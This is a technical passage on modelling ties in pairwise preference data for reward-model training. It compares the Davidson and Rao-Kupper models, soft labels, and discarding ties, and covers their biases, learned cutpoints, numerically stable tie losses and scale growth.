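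Davidson's model can be explained in other ways, though none is as natural. In Agresti's version, an annotator who has narrowed the choice to two neighbouring answers, such as "first" and "equal", makes a noisy judgement between them. The softmax form suggests an annotator who treats "equal" as a third option with its own random appeal, unrelated to the errors in perceiving the two responses. The model is also related to a race in discrete steps, in which two competitors tie if they finish on the same step. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) gives formulas that fit such a race and reports a 2021 proof by Baker and Scarf that Davidson's model matches a reversed form of the race model, but only under restrictions on the parameters.

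### The two tie curves compared

We can compare the curves by setting both models, as Chen and colleagues do, so that evenly matched responses tie half the time. This means ν = 1 for Davidson and c = ln 3 for Rao-Kupper.

| d | Davidson: first | Davidson: equal | Davidson: second | Rao-Kupper: equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 0.415 |
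| 2 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.776 | 0.210 | 0.014 | 0.046 |

As d grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model than in Rao-Kupper. "Equal" is the most probable answer while d is between −1.39 and 1.39 in Davidson's model, and between −0.85 and 0.85 in Rao-Kupper. For large d, Davidson's tie probability falls as e^(−d/2) and Rao-Kupper's as e^(−d), so the ratio between them keeps growing. At d = 8, Davidson predicts ties in 3.5% of comparisons and Rao-Kupper in 0.09%.

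With ν = 1, the Davidson column gives the same probabilities as asking two independent Bradley-Terry judges, each seeing half the reward difference, and recording a tie whenever they disagree. P(first) is therefore σ(d/2)², P(second) is σ(−d/2)², and P(equal) is the remainder.

However, comparing the models across a row exaggerates their difference. The same d represents a clearer win under Rao-Kupper, and training can stretch or shrink a reward model's scores to suit the loss. It is fairer to match the models on something observable, such as the stronger response's share of the decisive comparisons.

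| Stronger response's share of decisive comparisons | Davidson: equal | Rao-Kupper: equal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 81% | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| 94% | 0.317 | 0.246 |
| 99.4% | 0.137 | 0.046 |

When the decisive votes on a pair split four to one or closer, the two models predict nearly the same tie rate. Distinguishing them requires pairs with more lopsided votes and many judgements each, which reward model datasets seldom contain.

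### Slopes, and why the fitted ties add up

The slope of Davidson's loss is easy to calculate. Count "first" as 1, "equal" as 0 and "second" as −1. The slope with respect to d is half of the expected value, P(first) − P(second), minus half of the recorded one. If the recorded answer is a tie, the slope is therefore

½ [P(first) − P(second)]

which is zero at d = 0 and approaches one half as d grows. At d = 4 it is 0.38. The slope of the Rao-Kupper loss for the same tie is 0.94, and its limit is 1, which is why Chen and colleagues call the Rao-Kupper pull on ties more aggressive. For a recorded win by the first response at d = 4, the order reverses: the slope is −0.12 under Davidson and −0.05 under Rao-Kupper, so Davidson's loss goes on widening the gap for longer.

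The tie parameter has an even simpler slope. With respect to ln ν, it is P(equal) − 1 for a tie and P(equal) for a decisive comparison. At the best fit these slopes sum to zero over the training data, and therefore

sum of P(equal) over all comparisons = number of recorded ties

If annotators tied 300 of 1,000 pairs, the fitted tie probabilities in Davidson's model add up to 300. This holds for any neural network, even a bad one, as long as training brings ν to its optimum. The model may still assign high tie probabilities to the wrong pairs, and the totals may not match on new data. The Rao-Kupper model has no such guarantee, because the condition for its best c does not reduce to a count of ties.

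Firth and colleagues trace the property to the form of the model. Davidson's model is a full exponential family, a class of distributions in which the best fit makes the expected values of certain totals equal the observed ones. Here the totals are the number of ties and, for each item, its wins plus half its ties. So if every pair of items is compared equally often, the fitted strengths rank the items as a league table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie. A reward model has no separate parameter for each response, so the league-table result does not carry over to it, but the expected number of ties still equals the observed number at the best fit.

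The Davidson-Luce model of Firth and colleagues extends the same form to larger choice sets. Any subset of the items can tie for best, with a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the tied items' strengths times a parameter for ties of that size. Among outcomes with a single winner, the probabilities still follow Luce's axiom.

### The case for each model

The Rao-Kupper model is attractive mainly because it describes how annotators perceive a difference. This description also applies consistently to finer scales, because merging the grades of preference on each side leaves d unchanged. Merging the grades in an adjacent-categories model, however, does not generally produce a Davidson model.

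Under the assumptions of Davidson's model, the reward difference d is the log odds of a win against a loss, whether or not annotators may answer "equal". A developer who discards the ties and fits Bradley-Terry therefore still estimates d correctly. Under Rao-Kupper, the same procedure exaggerates the differences between responses. Davidson's tie probability also falls more slowly than Rao-Kupper's as the difference grows, so a careless "equal" on a pair with a clear winner distorts the fit less.

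Whether the choice axiom is plausible for ties depends on why annotators tie. Suppose d = 1 and the annotators who answered "equal" had to pick a response. Davidson's model implies that 73% of them would pick the stronger one, the same share as among annotators who had already chosen. Under Rao-Kupper the figure is 62%, because that model assumes they perceived only a small difference, sometimes in the wrong direction. The lower figure is easier to believe if they looked closely and saw little difference. If they answered "equal" out of haste or to avoid a decision, they may have perceived the difference as well as the other annotators did, and Davidson's 73% is reasonable.

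## What a binary loss does with ties

Developers who keep the two-answer Bradley-Terry loss can discard a tie, have the annotator choose a winner anyway, choose one at random, or give the tie a soft label of 0.5, halfway between a loss and a win. The soft label goes back at least to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. The researchers split the target evenly between two clips rated equally good and dropped pairs that people could not compare.

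### Coin flips and half-wins

Let t be the target, 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. The binary loss is

−t ln σ(d) − (1 − t) ln σ(−d)

With t = ½ this becomes

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d) = ln(2 cosh(d/2))

which is lowest at d = 0, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69. Its slope is σ(d) − ½, so a soft label pulls the scores of tied responses together. At d = 4 the slope is 0.48, between the 0.38 of Davidson's loss and the 0.94 of Rao and Kupper's for the same tie.

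Now suppose a coin flip decides which of the tied responses is labelled the winner. At d = 4 the loss is 0.02 if the first response wins and 4.02 if the second wins. The average is 2.02, the same as with a soft label. The two are equal at every d because the soft-label loss is defined as the average of the losses for the two possible winners. Random forced choices and soft labels therefore have the same expected loss and expected gradient, and both split each tie evenly between the two responses.

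A coin flip adds noise that a soft label avoids. Each flip moves the slope up or down by ½ from its average, whatever d is. Over a large dataset the flips cancel, but most pairs appear only once, and a large network trained for several passes can fit the individual flips and learn different rewards for tied responses. A soft label gives the network no false winner to fit. Entering each tie twice with opposite winners, as EditReward does, also avoids the noise and doubles the tie's weight.

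### What each method recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show without assuming the Bradley-Terry model is true that its loss equals, up to a constant, the average mismatch (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the win rates in the data and those the scores predict. Training therefore reproduces the win rates in the labels as closely as a set of scores can, and those win rates depend on how ties are treated.

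For a single pair with many judgements, the best fit is the log odds of the average target. Write d̂ for this recovered difference:

- discarding: d̂ = ln [P(first) / P(second)]
- splitting: d̂ = ln [(P(first) + ½ P(equal)) / (P(second) + ½ P(equal))]

Suppose the true d is 1 and annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, as in the earlier worked example. They answer "first", "equal" and "second" in 47.5%, 41.5% and 10.9% of cases. Discarding the ties leaves odds of 47.5 to 10.9, so the estimate of d is the logarithm of those odds, 1.47. Splitting the ties evenly gives odds of 68.3 to 31.7 and an estimate of 0.77. If annotators follow Davidson's model with ν = 1 instead, the shares are 38.7%, 47.0% and 14.3%. Discarding the ties then gives exactly 1, as Luce's axiom requires, while splitting them gives exactly 0.5.

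| True d | Rao-Kupper true: discard | Rao-Kupper true: split | Davidson true: discard | Davidson true: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 3.51 | 4 | 2 |

The formulas for splitting simplify to

- Rao-Kupper: d̂ = ln [(cosh c + e^d) / (cosh c + e^(−d))]
- Davidson: d̂ = ln [(ν + e^(d/2)) / (ν + e^(−d/2))]

With ν = 1, splitting ties halves every difference d. For any other positive ν, it still removes about half of a large difference, so the error grows without limit as d increases. Under Rao-Kupper, the error levels off. Splitting ties reduces a difference by at most ln cosh c, which is 0.51 here, and discarding them increases it by at most c, or 1.10.

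In all four columns, d̂ is zero when d is zero and rises with d, so both methods preserve the order of two responses and distort only how far apart they are.

These figures are for single pairs, but a reward model has to fit all pairs with one score per response. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0 under Rao-Kupper. After ties are discarded, neighbours should be 1.47 apart and the outer two 2.80, but twice 1.47 is 2.94, so no set of scores satisfies both. The fit puts neighbours 1.47 apart if annotators compare only neighbours, and about 1.44 apart if they compare all three pairs equally often. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, the best Bradley-Terry reward depends on which responses the developer sampled for comparison. Discarding ties adds to this dependence, because it removes half of the judgements on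 evenly matched pairs and under 5% of those at d = 4.

### The bias from random forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the Rao-Kupper result for splitting as a theorem about forced choices. They imagine that annotators first answer with three options, and that the developer then asks them to name a winner in the pairs they called equal. Their key assumption is that annotators pick each of the tied responses with equal probability. The forced dataset then contains "first" with probability P(first) + ½ P(equal), and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data reproduces that rate. In the authors' notation,

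d̂ = d + ln [(2θ + (1 + θ²) e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ e^(−d))]

The logarithmic term is the bias. Its sign is always opposite to that of d, so forced choices make every preference look weaker than it is. Its size never exceeds ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which equals the ln cosh c found above because θ = e^c. This bound is 0.22 for θ = 2, 0.96 for θ = 5 and 1.62 for θ = 10.

How much that matters depends on the usual size of d. Liu, Ge and Zhu report that 83.6% of the average differences from the ten HH-RLHF reward models lay between −0.6 and 2.94. With θ = 5, the value in their larger experiments, splitting removes 44% of a difference near zero and 29% of a difference of 2.94. But θ = 5 implies a high tie rate, two-thirds for evenly matched responses. With θ = 2, splitting removes only 11% of a difference near zero.

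One simulation generated a random true reward, labelled pairs with the Rao-Kupper model and assigned random winners to the ties. It then trained one network with the tie model and an identical one with Bradley-Terry. The average error in the reward difference was larger for Bradley-Terry by 0.021, 0.024 and 0.035 at θ = 2, 5 and 10. These gaps are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the bounds. The comparison also favours the tie model because that model generated the labels.

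The bias can be undone because each d̂ corresponds to exactly one d. The correction is to give the loss d plus its bias in place of d. At d = 1 and θ = 3, the loss then receives 0.77, the difference that fits the forced labels, so training settles at the true difference of 1. When the winner is ahead, the correction subtracts a positive margin from its lead, so the reward model has to separate the scores further to reach the same loss. This adaptive margin grows with the lead, from zero up to ln cosh c. Liu, Ge and Zhu liken their correction to the adaptive margin that Meta used for Llama 2's reward models and to a version of DPO in which the winner has to lead by a set offset.

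Read literally, however, their algorithm goes in the opposite direction. It solves the equation for the larger difference that would shrink to the current one, and puts that larger difference into the loss. In the example, training would then settle at about 0.58, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.77. This may be a slip in the write-up. The paper reports better DPO results with the offset, but that doesn't show which version the authors ran.

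The correction also depends on the coin-flip assumption, which is doubtful when a person makes the forced choice. If annotators go by the small difference they perceived, so that 62% of the ties at d = 1 go to the stronger response, the overall win rate is 73% and Bradley-Terry recovers d = 1 without bias. Applying the margin that is correct for coin flips would then inflate the difference to 1.29. The HelpSteer2 annotators often had a consistent preference between equally rated responses, which suggests that forced choices carry some real information. But an annotator can give two responses the same grade on a five-point scale without considering them equal, so this doesn't rule out coin flips on true ties.

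### The case for soft labels

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that splitting is the right way to treat ties. They code each answer as a number Z, which is 1 for "first", 0.5 for "equal" and 0 for "second". Their one assumption, marginal unbiasedness, is that for every pair the average of Z equals the probability that a random member of the population prefers the first response.

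If that probability is 0.8, annotators could answer "first" 60% of the time and "equal" 40%, or "first" 70%, "equal" 20% and "second" 10%. Both average 0.8, so the assumption places few restrictions on how often annotators answer "equal". The paper calls it the "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

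Under this assumption, adding an "equal" option leaves the target of training unchanged. The binary loss is affine in the label, meaning that its graph against Z is a straight line, so its average over many labels equals its value at the average label. Let p be the reward model's predicted chance that the first response wins. With 60% wins and 40% ties, the expected loss is

0.6 × (−ln p) + 0.4 × (−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

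which is also the expected loss from forced answers that split 80 to 20. Either way, it is lowest at p = 0.8. The same argument works for a suitably generalised hinge loss, which penalises the reward model until the winner leads by a fixed margin, and for DPO.

With unlimited data, then, the format of the answers would not matter. The paper uses Rademacher complexity to show a benefit with limited data. This is the largest sum of losses that any network in the class can reach when each example's loss is multiplied by a random +1 or −1, averaged over the random signs. A high value means the class can fit pure noise, which weakens the guarantee that a low training loss will carry over to new data.

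The theorem shows that if random rounding turns finer labels into coarser ones without changing their average, the finer labels never have higher complexity. Flipping a coin for each tie is rounding of this kind, so soft labels never have higher complexity than forced binary labels. The theorem holds because the largest sum is a convex function of the labels, so by Jensen's inequality, extra randomness in the labels cannot lower its average. The theorem doesn't quantify the gain, and it doesn't cover discarding ties, which changes both the amount of data and the win rates.

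### Experiments with four kinds of label

To test the theory, Liu, Pan and colleagues trained two small reward models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of about 77,000 comparisons. The collection has only binary labels, so they scored every pair with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and converted the score differences into win probabilities. They used these probabilities directly as labels, or rounded them at random to five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), three levels or two. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same collection and on the RewardBench benchmark.

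| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On held-out pairs, the differences are within the variation between runs. On RewardBench, going from two levels to three raises both models' scores by about 3.5 points, far more than that variation.

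People's ties would probably bring a smaller gain, because the labels in this experiment came from rounding each probability to one of its two nearest levels. A pair with a win probability of 0.73 therefore became a win for the stronger response 46% of the time and a tie 54% of the time, and never a win for the weaker response. Binary rounding chose the weaker response 27% of the time. The three-level labels thus removed every judgement in favour of the weaker response, but human annotators with an "equal" button still make some. In the Rao-Kupper example, 11% choose the weaker response. Since the labels satisfy marginal unbiasedness by design, the experiment cannot test whether people's ties do.

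A second experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

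When the training data contains only ties, a reward model can minimise the loss by giving every response the same score, and accuracy collapses. In the other mixtures, including some ties improves held-out accuracy by one or two points, while RewardBench results rise and fall without a pattern. Accuracy holds up even when ties replace 75% of the decisive comparisons. The paper argues, without running the comparison, that a developer who discards ties is worse off than the 0% row suggests, because discarding them also shrinks the dataset.

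The size of the scores changed much more than their order. Measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities, Gemma's cross-entropy loss was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. Always giving each response a 50% probability would produce a loss of 0.69, so Gemma without ties was far too confident, despite being over 93% accurate. This is probably because the stronger response always won in the decisive labels, so nothing in them limited how large the score differences should be. It is an extreme case of the exaggeration that discarding ties causes under Rao-Kupper.

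*RENEW* compares discarding ties with giving them soft labels, though for world models and with a noiseless computer judge. With 10,000 labels, the largest change was on the puzzle game Sokoban. Soft labels lowered the prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 with uniformly chosen comparisons, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with comparisons focused on uncertain situations. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

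### Which difference is the true one

In the Rao-Kupper example, both groups would calculate that splitting ties recovers a difference of 0.77. Liu, Ge and Zhu would consider this wrong because the true difference is d in the tie model, which is 1, while Liu, Pan and colleagues would consider it correct because they define the reward difference as the log odds of the population's win rate, which is 68%. Liu, Pan and colleagues see no need for a tie model. They argue that the probability of a draw is useful for predicting football results, but that a reward model only has to capture the general direction of preferences, and the threshold is one more setting to tune.

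The two papers differ less in their assumptions about people than in their conclusions. If annotators who tie would choose at random when forced to pick, the win rate with two options equals wins plus half the ties with three, as marginal unbiasedness requires. A developer can check this by showing the same pairs to two groups and giving only one of them an "equal" option. At d = 1 and θ = 3, if annotators who would otherwise tie instead choose based on what they perceived, the forced group would choose the first response 73% of the time, while wins plus half the ties would come to 68% in the other group. With about 540 judgements in each group, that gap would be two standard errors wide, and it would count against both papers' assumptions.

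If the two rates agree, it is hard to tell from the data which difference is true. Under the Rao-Kupper model, log odds after splitting ties do not quite add up across pairs. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts an 83.4% win rate for the outer pair, while exact addition predicts 82.3%. Detecting that difference of 1.1 points would take thousands of judgements.

The better argument for a tie model is stability. Suppose new instructions encourage annotators to answer "equal" more readily, and θ rises from 3 to 5. Under Rao-Kupper, d stays at 1, but the difference recovered by splitting ties falls from 0.77 to 0.58, although the responses being compared are the same. Marginal unbiasedness rules out this fall by assumption. The argument for the win rate is that a developer can calculate it from the annotators' answers without assuming a particular curve for ties. The choice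 of curve also matters, because switching between Rao-Kupper and Davidson changes the result as much as deciding whether to model ties.

### When the size of a difference matters

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. This is right for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, and the biases in the recovery table do no harm in that case.

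Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift also uses the size of the reward difference, d. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1 and a true difference of 1, the factor should be 2.7. Under Rao-Kupper it becomes 4.4 if ties are discarded and 2.2 if they are split. Developers usually try several values of β, which can correct an error that scales every difference equally. For example, if splitting halves every difference, halving β restores the intended policy. Rao-Kupper errors vary with the size of the difference, so no single β corrects them all. With θ = 3, splitting removes 25% of a very small difference and 12% of a difference of 4.

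Summing several reward models is riskier. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) compares two responses with a reference on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both. The other wins 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second, and their summed Bradley-Terry rewards are equal. If annotators often declare ties on the first quality, and splitting those ties halves its rewards, the uneven response leads by 1.2. If the same happens on the second quality instead, the balanced response leads by 1.2. Each reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but the treatment of ties determines which response the policy learns to prefer.

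The same paper cautions against treating the true d as the ideal reward. With β = 1, moving from a response that beats the reference 99% of the time to one that beats it 99.9% of the time multiplies the odds by 10, although a person would hardly notice the improvement. The paper therefore replaces the reward r with ln σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. This reduces the factor to 1.01. The transformation also depends on the size of the reward differences. If splitting has halved them, a response that beats the reference 99% of the time is treated as one that beats it 91% of the time, and the policy keeps a stronger incentive to improve answers that are already good.

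## Training a reward model with learned cutpoints

A tie model leaves the reward network unchanged and adds one parameter, the cutpoint c, which all comparisons share. Most of the practical difficulties concern c. A developer has to keep it positive and prevent training from driving it to zero or infinity.

### One training step

Training with the ordinal cross-entropy loss repeats the following steps for each batch of comparisons:

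1. Run the network on the prompt with the first response and again with the second, which gives the scores r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract them to get d = r₁ − r₂.
3. Compute c = e^a, where a is the number that the optimiser actually trains.
4. Compute the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded answer, given d and c.
5. Average this over the batch and add a penalty on c, if the developer uses one.
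6. Calculate the gradients, and update the network weights and a together.

The exponential in step 3 keeps c positive for any value of a. Afsharrad and colleagues use the same device, and warn that it can cause numerical problems if a becomes very negative. They also considered training the cutpoints directly and moving them apart after any step that brings them too close together. In other runs, they updated the cutpoints only once every several steps. Updating them less often did no better than updating everything together, so they kept the simpler scheme.

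The two kinds of parameter need very different learning rates. Afsharrad and colleagues chose 0.000001 for the network and 0.001 for the cutpoint parameters. Even the higher rate limits how far c can move. Their HelpSteer2 training set has 8,677 comparisons, so eight passes in batches of 64 take about 1,085 updates. With Adam, a common optimiser, each step is roughly as large as the learning rate, so a could move by about 1.1 in total, which changes c by a factor of three. A cutpoint that started at 0.01 would never get near 1, so the starting value needs to be sensible.

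Researchers outside preference learning also commonly fit a network and its cutpoints together. Śliwa and Adamczyk (2026), in *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game*, use the same likelihood to train a small network that gives each monster a single score and to learn the boundaries between more than twenty power levels.

### Computing the loss for a tie

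The loss for a win is −ln σ(d − c), which standard software evaluates safely. The loss for a tie, −ln [σ(d + c) − σ(d − c)], is riskier because it subtracts two numbers that may be almost equal. For d = 8 and c = ln 3, the two numbers are 0.9999 and 0.9990, and the correct loss is 7.02. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that Afsharrad and colleagues use in training, both round to 1, so their difference is 0 and the computed loss is infinite. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same problem occurs when d reaches about 17.

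Multiplying out the logistic functions gives a safer form:

σ(d + c) − σ(d − c) = σ(c + d) σ(c − d) (1 − e^(−2c))

The loss for a tie is therefore

−ln σ(c + d) − ln σ(c − d) − ln(1 − e^(−2c))

No term now subtracts two nearly equal probabilities. The first two have the form −ln σ(x), which equals ln(1 + e^(−x)), or softplus(−x) in most libraries. For the third, "expm1" computes e^x − 1 accurately even when x is close to zero. At d = 8, the three terms are 0.0001, 6.90 and 0.12, for a total of 7.02.

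σ(c + d) is the probability that the perceived difference lies above −c, so that the annotator does not answer "second". σ(c − d) is the probability that it lies below c, so that the annotator does not answer "first". The third term depends only on c. It is small when the band of ties is wide, but grows without limit as c approaches zero. Its value is 0.12 at c = ln 3, 1.71 at c = 0.1 and 3.92 at c = 0.01. A single recorded tie therefore makes the loss infinite at c = 0.

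Without the third term, c can fall to zero. Suppose all pairs are evenly matched and annotators tie on 20% of them. The full loss is lowest at c = ln 1.5, or 0.41, which predicts exactly 20% ties. Without the third term, each tie pushes c up with a slope of at most 1, and each decisive comparison pushes it down with a slope of at least ½. Since 80% of the comparisons are decisive, c falls to zero. The same happens with evenly matched pairs whenever ties make up a third of the comparisons or less.

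The loss without the third term is the immediate-threshold loss, one of several that Pedregosa and colleagues analyse, and it suits fixed cutpoints. The all-threshold loss also lacks the third term but avoids the collapse, because its extra term for wins, −ln σ(d + c), pushes c upwards. In the example with 20% ties, its minimum is at the same c as that of the ordinal cross-entropy.

Davidson's loss needs no such care, because the standard cross-entropy function already handles a three-way softmax stably.

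### How strongly each answer moves the scores

The slope of the loss with respect to d determines how strongly a comparison acts on the two scores. The slope for r₁ is the same number, and for r₂ it is the same number with the opposite sign. For a tie, the slope follows from the decomposition. The term −ln σ(c + d) contributes −σ(−c − d), which is −P(second), and −ln σ(c − d) contributes σ(d − c), which is P(first). The total is

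P(first) − P(second)

For a tied pair, the slope of Davidson's loss with respect to the score difference d is half the difference between the model's two win probabilities. With a soft label of ½, the slope is σ(d) − ½. Both slopes, like that of the cutpoint loss, are zero at d = 0, and at any other d training moves the two scores closer together.

The table gives the slopes at d = 1, with c = ln 3 and ν = 1. A negative slope means a training step widens the first response's lead.

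| Loss | "First" recorded | "Equal" recorded | "Second" recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties discarded | −0.27 | – | 0.73 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft label for ties | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Rao-Kupper | −0.52 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Davidson | −0.38 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

For a tie, the Rao-Kupper loss has a larger slope than the soft-label loss because it counts the tie as a full win for each side, while a soft label counts it as half a win for each. As c approaches zero, the Rao-Kupper slope approaches twice the soft-label slope. A wider band of ties reduces the Rao-Kupper slope, since a reward difference of 1 is then less surprising in a tied pair.

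For a win by the first response, the Rao-Kupper slope is

−σ(c − d) = −[1 − P(first)]

This is the Bradley-Terry slope shifted by c: a response that leads by d gets the push that Bradley-Terry would give it at a lead of d − c. The push is stronger because "first" is now a more informative answer. Under Bradley-Terry it shows only that the perceived difference was above zero, whereas here it shows that the difference exceeded c. At d = 1 the push is about twice as strong, and for large leads the ratio approaches e^c, which is 3 in this example. Davidson's model gives

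−[P(second) + ½ P(equal)]

which equals the Bradley-Terry slope at d = 0 and exceeds it by a growing factor as the lead increases. Chen and colleagues derive the same expressions for DPO, where the coefficient β multiplies each of them when the gradient passes back to the log-probabilities.

Ties offset the stronger push from wins, so the rewards do not overshoot. If annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with d = 1, the three slopes, weighted by the probabilities of the answers (0.475, 0.415 and 0.109), add up to zero, so on average the rewards do not change. If the developer keeps the cutpoint but drops the ties, the slopes no longer cancel and the rewards spread too far apart.

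The cutpoint has slopes of its own. A win for the first response gives 1 − P(first), a win for the second gives 1 − P(second), and a tie gives

−[P(first) + P(second)] − 2/(e^(2c) − 1)

Decisive comparisons therefore always narrow the band and ties widen it. At d = 1 and c = ln 3, the slopes are 0.52, 0.89 and −0.83, and their probability-weighted average is again zero.

The last fraction behaves like 1/c when c is small, so a single tie could push a very small cutpoint far upwards. Training a = ln c also avoids this, because it multiplies every slope by c, so the slope for a tie approaches −1 instead of growing without bound.

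### Convexity and consistency

The ordinal cross-entropy is jointly convex in d and c, so any local minimum is global. Pedregosa and colleagues prove this for any number of ordered answers and believe they are the first to do so. For three answers, the decomposition makes the proof short. Each −ln σ term is a convex function of a sum or difference of d and c, −ln(1 − e^(−2c)) is convex because its slope increases with c, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

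If a developer freezes the network and trains only its final linear layer and c, the problem is therefore convex. Optimizing log c instead of c makes the problem non-convex, but it cannot create new minima because it only changes the variable. Training the full network is not convex under any of these losses, including Bradley-Terry.

A loss can be easy to minimise and still lead to poor predictions. Pedregosa and colleagues use Fisher consistency to study this problem. With the answers numbered 1 for "second", 2 for "equal" and 3 for "first", the error of a prediction is its distance from the recorded answer. A loss is consistent for this measure if minimising it also minimises the expected distance, given unlimited data and no restrictions on the fitted functions. They show that the cumulative-link loss is consistent when its curve equals one half at zero, as the logistic curve does.

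The prediction that minimises the expected distance is the median answer. For a reward model, this means predicting "first" if d is above c, "second" if d is below −c, and "equal" in between, so the cutpoints are the decision boundaries. Choosing the most probable answer is a different rule, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. At d = 1 and c = ln 3, for example, the median answer is "equal" and the most probable is "first". When c is below ln 2, "equal" is never the most probable answer, but the median rule still predicts it for d between −c and c.

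Consistency does not limit the error of a model whose loss is close to the minimum but still above it. For the logistic all-threshold loss with three answers, the theory of Pedregosa and colleagues implies that the excess distance is at most twice the square root of the excess loss. They found no such bound for the cumulative-link loss, and they give a counterexample showing that this bound fails for it. In reward terms, their example has d = 0.075 and c = 0.025 for a pair on which annotators almost always answer "second". The median rule predicts "first", which is wrong by two levels. The bound would require an excess loss of at least about 1, but the excess cumulative-link loss is only about 0.74.

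The second limit matters more for reward models. The proof lets the two boundaries vary freely from pair to pair, whereas a reward model uses the same c for every pair. Pedregosa and colleagues can restore consistency under an extra condition they call "very stringent". The odds of "second" against the other two answers, divided by the odds of "second" or "equal" against "first", must be the same for every pair.

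In the Rao-Kupper model this ratio is e^(−2c), so the condition holds if the model is true. The ratio is 1 for the blunt and gentle answers that never tied, and 1/361 for the near-copies that tied 90% of the time. A reward model must also express every d as a difference between two scores, a restriction the theorem doesn't cover. The guarantee therefore applies when annotators behave as the model assumes, but doesn't cover the cases where a developer would most want reassurance.

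### Rewards and cutpoints that grow without limit

When a reward model and its cutpoints fit every training answer, the loss does not limit the scale of the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues state this as a theorem for any number of ordered answers. With three possible answers, a perfect fit means that d > c for each "first", d < −c for each "second" and −c < d < c for each tie. Multiplying all the rewards and c by the same number k > 1 then lowers the loss, which tends to zero as k increases, so no finite solution is optimal.

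To prove it, take the answers in turn. The loss for a recorded "first" becomes −ln σ(k(d − c)). Since d − c is positive, σ rises towards 1 as k grows, and the loss falls steadily towards zero. The case of "second" is the mirror image. For a tie, the scaled loss is

−ln σ(k(c + d)) − ln σ(k(c − d)) − ln(1 − e^(−2kc))

Both c + d and c − d are positive, so all three terms fall steadily to zero as k grows. At any finite setting, each recorded answer has a probability below 1, so the total loss is above zero and a larger k always lowers it. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the limit but not the steady fall, which the decomposition shows for three answers.

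Plain Bradley-Terry has the same weakness. If every winner in the training data scores higher than its loser, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the scores larger. A reward model can double its scores by doubling the weights of its last layer. The cutpoint therefore does not create the problem, although it gives the developer one more parameter to monitor.

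Contradictory answers limit how large the cutpoint c can grow. If two annotators pick opposite winners for the same pair, their combined loss is at least 2 ln(1 + e^c), which rises with c, so c has to stay finite. But most pairs appear only once, so this limit is often absent.

To keep the scale under control, Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared cutpoints to the loss. They tried λ = 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset. They report instability below 0.1, but the only value they tried in that range was 0.

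They plot three of these settings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, which has three levels of preference on each side of "equal". With λ = 0, the cutpoints grew throughout training, the outermost ones fastest, and the rewards of chosen and rejected responses kept moving apart. With λ = 1, the cutpoints settled within the first 100,000 steps. (These steps presumably count comparisons, because eight passes over the data take only about 5,000 updates.) With λ = 0.1, the cutpoints repeatedly stayed level for a while and then jumped. The cutpoints around "equal" settled sooner than the outer ones.

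Rewards became unreliable during the jumps, so the researchers did not select checkpoints from those periods. With either penalty, rewards on the training data levelled off at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

These curves agree with the theorem but don't quite test it. In the run for which the paper plots accuracy, the model placed only about 85% of the training answers at exactly the right level, so the theorem's condition did not hold. The scale drifted upward over eight passes, but that doesn't show that its best value is infinite.

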